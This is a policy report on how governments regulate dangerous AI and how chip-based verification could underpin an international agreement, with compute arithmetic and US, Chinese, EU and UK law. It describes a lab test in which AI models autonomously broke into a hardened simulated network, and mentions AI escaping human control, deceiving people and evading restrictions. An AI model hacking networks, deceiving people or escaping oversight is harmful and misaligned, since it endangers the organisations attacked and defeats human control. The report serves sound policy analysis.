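# International Agreement on Dangerous Uses of AI: Government Positions and the Prospects for Hardware-Based Rules

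## Dangerous uses of AI and the role of chips

An international agreement on dangerous uses of artificial intelligence (AI) would commit governments to keep AI systems from causing large-scale harm, or from helping people to cause it. Governments differ on what such an agreement should restrict. It could restrict what people do with AI, which AI models companies may build and release, or who may own and run AI chips, the specialized processors on which advanced models depend. Researchers have drafted several agreements, and Koopmanschap and Barten observed in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that these drafts rely heavily on rules about chips. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip.) Such rules are attractive because inspectors can physically count chips.

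### The dangers governments cite

Four dangers come up repeatedly: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, military decisions that no human makes, and AI systems that slip out of human control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives governments a common reference for most of these. More than 100 experts wrote it, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*. The report makes no policy recommendations. A summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, *Expert report identifies AI risks recommends solutions*, puts cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions". The distinction matters for anyone writing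 rules because a malfunction, unlike a malicious use, may have no culprit.

Loss of control is the most speculative of the four, though heads of government now talk about it openly. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

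When AI is used in military decisions, the dangerous user is a government. The fear is that software will pick targets, or advise on a nuclear launch, faster than any officer can check it. Laws against criminals and terrorists do not address this danger, so armed states would have to make promises to each other.

Biological and chemical weapons raise a different worry, that a model might supply expertise an attacker lacks. Public evidence is limited, partly because publishing it is risky. Researchers who report on AI help with weapons development may break national security laws or weapons treaties, and much of the relevant data is classified, according to findings by Bengio and colleagues reported in ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*. Some testing is public. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, published a study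 of whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting who may download the tools is less effective than it seems.

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. ASIS International, citing the same findings, notes that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI (the most capable current models) could transform cyber operations within months. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that China's top intelligence official had voiced similar concerns. Martin added in September that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record rate of software patches. Two months later,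 with investigations still under way, Burnham said that the speed and nature of an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions suggested that AI tools had enabled it.

The strongest current example is a laboratory test described in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Zero Energy is a simulated company network. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it had no weak route planted for models to find, and it had stronger security controls. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, at a median cost of about $168, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an easier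 network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Some of the conditions favored the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than the designers intended. The result therefore does not establish whether the publicly available version could rob a real company with active defenders, but it shows that a model can get through a hardened network on its own for the price of a hotel room. The institute regards this as a lower bound on what these models can do.

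### Rules on uses, models and hardware

A government that wanted to prevent such an attack on a real company could step in at several points.

One kind of rule restricts particular uses. Examples include laws against breaking into computers, a ban on making pathogens for weapons, and a pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. Such a rule has the large advantage of leaving every harmless use of AI alone. But it relies on fear of punishment or on investigators catching a plot in time. It does little against a criminal the police cannot identify or a foreign state they cannot reach, and if an AI system acts against everybody's wishes, there may be no wrongdoer to deter.

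A rule about models applies earlier, to the developer. It might require tests before release, safeguards that make the model refuse to help with hacking, or checks on customers. OpenAI does some of this voluntarily. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for high-risk cybersecurity requests and extra vetting for customers who want broader access. A law could require the same. But these protections depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it afterwards. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. It cautioned that the finding does not predict whether open-weight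 models will repeat the larger jumps that closed models have made since. Still, a rule that binds only the leading closed developers would probably delay the spread of dangerous cyber abilities by months rather than years.

Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the training data, so that an open-weight model never learns it. The institute tested this on protein models and found it effective, but the effect may not last if someone trains the model further.

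Hardware-based rules apply to chips or to the buildings that house them. They can take effect earliest of all, before a dangerous model exists, by keeping chips from a developer or stopping a large training run. They are also blunt, because the same chip can help design a vaccine or a toxin. And they become much less effective once a model is finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest successful attack took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, too little for a chip inspector to notice among a data center's ordinary traffic. To prevent that attack, a hardware-based rule would have to apply mainly while someone is building the model, or else control every large site that could run it.

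### Training, inference and FLOP

That difference between building and running a model matters throughout the debate. Training builds or changes a model by passing huge quantities of data through it and gradually adjusting its parameters, the many numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. A big training run can occupy thousands of chips for months, while a single answer needs a few chips briefly. But a company serving millions of customers, or running thousands of AI agents at once, needs a great many chips for inference too.

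Compute is the computing power that either activity uses. It is usually measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, while speed is measured in FLOP per second. The two names are easy to confuse, and a rule can set its limit on either quantity.

Suppose a developer owns 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips and wants to do a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which American rules have used as a compute threshold (the amount of compute above which a rule applies). Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so assume they average 40% of that speed.

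- Useful speed of the cluster: 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.
- Time needed: 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days.

With 100,000 chips, the same run would take 29 days if the developer could keep utilization at 40%. With 1,000, it would take almost eight years. The core of the case for controlling chips is that a developer who can get only 1,000 of them cannot do this run in any useful time. A better training method would undermine that case. If it reached the same ability with a tenth of the operations, the 10,000-chip cluster would need 29 days and the 1,000-chip cluster 290.

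A cluster of 10,000 H100s is hard to overlook because it draws roughly 10 megawatts, by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, or 240,000 kilowatt-hours a day. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

### A short list of suppliers

Very few companies can make such chips. The Dutch firm ASML alone makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to fabricate almost all of the world's advanced processors, including those that Nvidia designs. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data as fast as the processor can use it. Only three firms produce this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC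 also dominates the final step, joining processor and memory in a single package, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative at a comparable scale or yield.

Every new frontier AI chip passes through a handful of factories, so a government with access to them could record each chip at fabrication and follow it through testing, packaging and installation. Koopmanschap and Barten judge this technically sufficient to keep new chips under control today, because in the worst case governments could halt production. They consider only the engineering and set aside legal and commercial obstacles and states' objections about sovereignty, which may well be harder to overcome. Tracking new production also wouldn't cover chips already sold. They cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which the 10,000 in the example above would be about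 one in every 2,000.

Software has no such choke point, because a trained model is a file. A thief can copy it without removing the original, send it across a border in an afternoon, and store it on equipment that fits in a suitcase. Ansari names three properties that set compute apart from data, algorithms and finished models. Compute is detectable, because large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity; excludable, because a seller or a government can refuse to supply it; and quantifiable, because FLOP give a measurable proxy for what a model can do. Quantifiability is the weakest of the three, because the relationship between FLOP and capability changes whenever training methods improve. Ansari also warns that the concentration of chipmaking makes hardware-based rules workable only for a limited period, which is already getting shorter.

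Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking chips rather than relying on finding data centers, though they would monitor data centers too. Data centers are bigger than chips, but a secret one may be hard to find, and developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites, so that several modest buildings can do the work of one large one. A chip that inspectors have tracked since the factory remains in their records wherever its owner puts it.

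### What a hardware-based rule can require

The least demanding requirement is to know where the chips are. Inspectors could visit declared data centers, count the chips and leave cameras behind. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start on this immediately if they gave inspectors access. Chips could also report their rough location. For example, a chip could answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show the maximum distance between them. This would require chips that resist tampering better than most do now.

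A stricter rule would check what the chips do. An operator might keep a register of all its work to show that the unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden training run. In the example above, the run uses about 69 million chip-hours, and 10,000 chips supply about 88 million in a year. The operator would have to account convincingly for more than 18 million of them, and for more if its chips could run above 40% utilization. Giving an inspector reason to trust such a register without revealing the operator's secrets is a hard technical problem.

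A rule could instead limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. That connection can carry text answers to customers, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train one model across many such groups. Other designs would make a chip stop after a set number of operations unless it received a new license.

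Verification and enforcement are separate tasks. Scher and Thiergart define verification as the processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is keeping to the rules, usually by detecting violations. Enforcement is whatever makes a party comply or penalizes it when it does not, and they leave it out of their study. If inspectors find 9,000 chips where the register lists 10,000, verification has succeeded, but recovering the other 1,000 is a matter of enforcement.

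Licensed chips blur the line between monitoring and enforcement because they stop working without permission. Whoever issues the licenses can shut down another country's data centers, and a state that would accept monitoring might refuse to give a rival that power. Ansari proposes a more modest standard for chips under a treaty. Like the seals that international nuclear inspectors use, the hardware need not be tamper-proof, but tampering must leave a mark. The other side would then know that something was wrong, and governments would decide how to respond.

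## What the United States and China do at home

The United States and China would each have to carry out any AI agreement under their own laws, which now have little in common. A Chinese company must register an AI service before offering it to the public, mainly so that regulators can control its content. The US federal government tests the most capable models before release only if their developers agree. California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans. A bill now in Congress would ban some kinds of AI, but it has little chance of passing soon.

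### The American preference for voluntary tests

President Donald Trump regards AI as a race. He told the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", claimed that the United States had a large lead over China and promised to keep it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He also repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

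That attitude has shaped policy since the start of his term. In January 2025 Trump revoked a 2023 order by President Joe Biden that, as the law firm Linklaters notes, had imposed testing and reporting duties on developers. Biden's order introduced the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP into American rules. A company planning a larger training run had to tell the government and share its safety test results.

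Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It never uses the phrase "AI safety", as Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* points out, but it raises similar concerns under names such as "control" and "novel national security risks". The plan lets developers decide whether to release open-weight models. It also assigns two Commerce Department bodies to test models for dangerous abilities. One of them is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Biden's officials had founded as the AI Safety Institute.

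CAISI evaluates AI models before release under agreements with their developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists the main risks as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements by June 2026, according to a software executive quoted in CPO Magazine.

Officials wanted more after April 2026, when Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software flaws. That announcement alarmed Washington into backing some safety measures, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Trump was still hesitant, and he canceled a signing ceremony set for 21 May because he disliked the text. He told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). On 2 June he signed a version without ceremony as Executive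 Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Both steps are voluntary. The order expressly bars using the framework to create a mandatory license, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) confirms that the government gains no authority to block a launch. If testers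 found that a new model could break into hardened networks, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in the British test, they could warn the developer and prepare defenses, but the developer would decide what to do next.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this works. The White House finished the detailed framework, which covers hacking ability, in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The document was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 29 September the White House announced a further order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with industry. At the announcement, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

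By November the testing center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raised concerns about the center's independence. A foreign government might well share those concerns, since it would have less reason to trust an American test result if the testers answered to people whose declared aim is to stay ahead.

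The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can investigate a company without its consent. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month Axios reported, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that the agency was relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. This power could give voluntary safety promises some force, since a company that advertises a safeguard and does not use it may be deceiving its customers. But the FTC acts after a company has done something wrong, and it does not approve models.

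### State laws that use a compute threshold

Trump revoked Biden's order, but state law still uses its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. If a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training run and 2 × 10²⁵ for further training, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies, even though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone. The law would not cover an equally capable model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

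Every developer of a frontier model must publish a basic report on it by the day of release. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and must follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which matters because a model can cause harm before any customer sees it.

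SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

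Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if it threatens lives. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. No official can block a model's release. A developer could publish an alarming test result, release the model the same day and still comply if its own framework allowed the release.

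New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's original text would have banned developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's, with the same compute threshold. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and it is creating an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

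The Trump administration wants to override state laws like these. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump responded in December by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so in March 2026 the administration sent Congress a framework for overriding state AI laws by statute. It had not become law by June, according to the executive in CPO Magazine.

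That month Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise in the House. Their *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) is a discussion draft, a text published for comment that has no legal force. It would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and write existing federal programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI. Still, compulsory federal audits would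 be a real change, because they would give the federal government evidence about American companies that did not depend on the companies' goodwill.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The sponsors want AI that remains legal to be audited and licensed. Once the rules were in place, companies would submit their plans to the department before development and need its approval before public release. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

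*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a public summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition is broad, since most researchers would call a system that merely matches people artificial general intelligence (AGI) and reserve "superintelligence" for something far beyond it. The ban also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its general intelligence.

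The bill would also outlaw systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. There are six listed traits, and one is enough. They include the abilities to:

- automate AI research and development, or greatly accelerate it;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- deceive humans;
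- modify its own functions.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside a company. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026) objects that this would ban models already in use. The article is an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, but its objection is strong because it relies on the sponsors' own press release. They stated there that today's models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI, and both abilities are on the list. Because the ban covers possession, someone who had downloaded an open-weight model with a listed trait might also be breaking the law by keeping it. Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

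Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he praised medical breakthroughs. That may be the intention, but a court would start from the text, which could cover almost any capable chatbot because such chatbots can write convincing lies.

The sponsors defend the bill's breadth by arguing that waiting is worse. Sanders said it is irresponsible to let a company build more advanced products if its own leaders admit they are losing control. Casar added that no other industry sets safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. Current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted a more measured approach. Other critics, some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.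 The pause would not depend on one, but the bill would direct the government to seek an agreement aimed at preventing superintelligence anywhere in the world, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

None of this is law. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has failed to agree on much milder rules, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Casar is already planning a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He proposed it in an interview released on 11 November and thought some Republicans might support it.

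Days earlier, the nonprofit evaluator METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, which gives the proposed ban some urgency. But Casar has not defined what the ban would cover. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which Reason found uses the term once and never defines it. An engineer who asks a model to fix a bug in training code is already using AI to build AI, so a workable law would have to specify how much of the research people must still do.

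### Registration and labeling in China

Chinese companies already need official clearance for many AI products. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven agencies issued in 2023. They are binding, but as departmental rules they rank below statutes and the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. A company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion must assess its security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, the company submits documents about its training data and safeguards, officials test the model, and the service opens once they accept the filing. Regulators can order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules.

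A Chinese national standard in force since November 2025, GB/T 45654, lists 31 risks that a company should check for and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The standard is formally voluntary, but companies have good reason to meet it because it indicates what regulators expect.

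Politics comes first among the 31 risks, followed by others such as discrimination, commercial secrets and personal rights. Just Security describes the same priorities, reporting that officials check whether a model agrees with "core socialist values" and that the model must refuse questions about events such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown. A model could pass these checks and still be good at writing malware.

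The 2023 measures also exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A laboratory can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without registering it. Registration also does not protect the many people abroad who download Chinese open-weight models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a House committee that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models (Chan (2026)).

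Labeling is compulsory too. Since September 2025, services have had to put a visible or audible mark on AI-generated content that might mislead people, and a hidden mark identifying the provider in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must look for these marks and warn users about content that appears synthetic. Four agencies issued the labeling measures, and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438, sets the technical details. Labels help against fraud and forged news but not against cyberattacks, because malware works whether or not it is labeled.

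### Chinese policy on catastrophic risk

Chinese documents that deal with weapons and loss of control have much less legal force. The most comprehensive is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in September 2025. It covers the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the revision gives more attention to systems that escape human control. It also proposes grading risks by how capable a system is, where people use it and how widely. The framework is guidance that companies are not legally required to follow. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, legally commits the state to better monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but it does not require developers to run any particular test.

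The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released in July 2025, is China's main statement to other countries. Just Security notes that it came out through the World AI Conference in Shanghai, not directly from the government. The plan promotes AI in industry, health care and agriculture, open-source development, and help for poorer countries. On safety, it proposes "timely risk assessment", graded management, emergency response and ways of tracing misuse. Just Security found it vaguer than the American plan of the same month, which lists categories of risk and assigns particular agencies to test for them. The Chinese plan creates no duties for companies or governments. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same time, partly to put itself at the center of AI diplomacy.

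Senior officials have been more direct. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos that disorderly competition between countries could make AI a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people neglect. President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that April that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as unprecedented opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. Martin reported that China's top intelligence official has also voiced concern about AI and cyberattacks. These statements show that China's leaders accept that AI could be dangerous on a large scale, but not that they would slow Chinese companies down.

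Chan's testimony helps explain why regulators have concentrated on products. He said Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through factories, hospitals and government offices rather than pursue AGI, although companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about reaching it. A government with those priorities would naturally regulate the services citizens use before it regulated training runs. That focus could change if Chinese models became much more capable. Chan estimated that they trailed the American frontier by only several months or more, despite American export controls on chips.

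### The two systems compared

| | US federal government | California and New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers named | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Weapons, AI-run crime and cyberattacks, loss of control | Binding rules: mainly unlawful content. Guidance: weapons, loss of control |
| Who must act before release | Nobody; developers may offer access | Frontier developers, who publish reports by the day of release | Providers of public services that could influence opinion, who register |
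| Who can stop a model | Nobody, under the testing framework | Nobody; the attorney general can seek fines | Regulators, who can withhold registration or suspend a service |
| Does compute trigger a duty? | No | Yes, above 10²⁶ FLOP | No |

*State entries include New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027.*

Chinese regulators have stronger powers over AI companies, but American state laws better identify the dangers. China could probably add weapons and hacking to its tests without a new statute, because its regulators already decide what a company must show before it launches a service. The US government's testers are more experienced, but Congress would have to make their tests compulsory. An agreement that both governments test frontier models before release would therefore require legislation mainly in the United States, where it is harder to pass. The larger gap in China's rules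 is internal use, since models the public can't use don't have to be registered.

In 2025, Just Security concluded that both governments expected to manage AI's risks after securing a competitive advantage, and that neither wanted strict safety measures that a rival might ignore. The American order of June 2026 changes this only a little. It followed a real scare about hacking and still leaves every release decision to the companies.

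Neither country's rules on AI models involve inspecting chips. Even in California, where using enough compute triggers a legal duty, the developer counts its own computing operations, and no official visits the data center to check the total.

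## What Europe, Britain and other governments do

The European Union also uses a compute threshold, set at a tenth of California's, and its officials can order a model off the market. Britain has a respected testing institute but no law that makes developers cooperate with it. South Korea's AI law has very small fines and Japan's has none, while India relies mainly on guidelines. None of their AI rules limit who may own or run AI chips.

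### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The law firm Cooley notes that it also covers foreign companies that place AI on the European market. An American or Chinese developer with European customers therefore has to comply.

Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI. Since February 2025 it has banned several outright, including:

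- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm;
- scoring citizens on their social behavior;
- predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime;
- reading employees' or pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons;
- live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious cases.

Breaking a ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026, covering AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The bans protect people's rights and dignity but do little about hacking, weapons or loss of control. The Act also exempts AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so it doesn't stop a government from letting software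 choose targets.

The Act addresses the larger dangers in a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Every provider of such a model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach this threshold in 29 days, compared with 290 days for California's.

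A provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough. This power, which California's law lacks, makes the European rule harder to avoid through better training methods, if officials notice the model.

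The provider of a systemic-risk model has four main duties. It must test the model, including by having people try to make it misbehave; assess and reduce the risks; report serious incidents; and secure the model and the equipment that houses it. The security duty comes closest to a hardware-based rule, but it is meant to keep thieves out of the data center and does not give inspectors access to check what the chips are doing.

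A code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories send the Commission a safety report before release. They have two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The duties apply whether or not a company signs, so Meta has to show some other way that it complies.

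The Commission's AI Office enforces this chapter. The duties began in August 2025, and the office's enforcement powers began a year later. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and require the provider to fix a problem. The Commission can restrict a model, have it withdrawn, or fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, 3% is €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum fine for a violation.

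The chapter still has gaps. A developer that uses a model only for internal work, without affecting anyone else's rights, can fall outside it. This is also the main weakness of China's rules. A withdrawal order would not reach copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. As in California, the developer counts its own compute, though European officials can question the figure.

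### The 2026 amendments

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, grades students, decides who gets credit or helps to run a power grid. Those rules were due on 2 August 2026. Legislators separated the AI amendments from a larger package and hurried them through so that the delay would take effect before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The delay took effect six days before the rules were due.

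| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The industry federation Leaseurope gives the two high-risk dates, and AKOS gives the date for marking. The law firm Cobalt points out that other transparency duties, such as a company's duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, were not delayed. The privacy association IAPP judges that the Act's overall structure remains intact. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the changes.

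The delay matters less for large-scale dangers than the headlines suggested. Most high-risk rules are about fairness and product safety, with critical infrastructure the main exception, and the duties for frontier models were already in force.

The Act has no rule on who may own AI chips or what the chips may compute. A separate European energy rule requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use every year. At roughly one kilowatt per H100, that threshold is about 500 chips. The reports were designed for energy policy and would not reveal a forbidden training run, but they give European officials a partial list of the sites an inspector would want to visit.

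### British testing without a British AI law

Britain regulates most AI "at the point of use", as a Foreign Office minister put it in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A bank that uses a model to refuse loans answers to the financial regulator and must obey data protection and equality law. The company that trained the model has few comparable duties.

The AI Security Institute covers part of this gap. Rishi Sunak's government founded it in 2023, and its tests of OpenAI's models on simulated networks are among the best public evidence on AI hacking. But developers take part voluntarily, and *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes the consequences. The institute has no guaranteed access to a model before release, companies need not tell it about incidents, and nobody has to act if it disagrees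 with a company's own safety assessment. British regulators also have no power to stop a launch.

British governments have come close to legislating before. In January 2025 ministers agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised a consultation "shortly" on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Twenty months later the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the business committee's chair in a letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

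On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses, called for a dedicated AI bill. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) proposes a single regulator with power to punish companies, a ban on some uses, and prior approval for others that carry a high risk. Everyone from the model's designer to its final user would have duties. The committee worried mainly about discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of challenging a computer's decision. Its examples, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), include sexual deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and face scanning in public. Such a bill would look much like the European Act's rules on uses.

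The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, has also proposed a much stricter measure, a ban on superintelligence. The day after the committee's report came out, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 members of the two Houses had asked Burnham to support the ban. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

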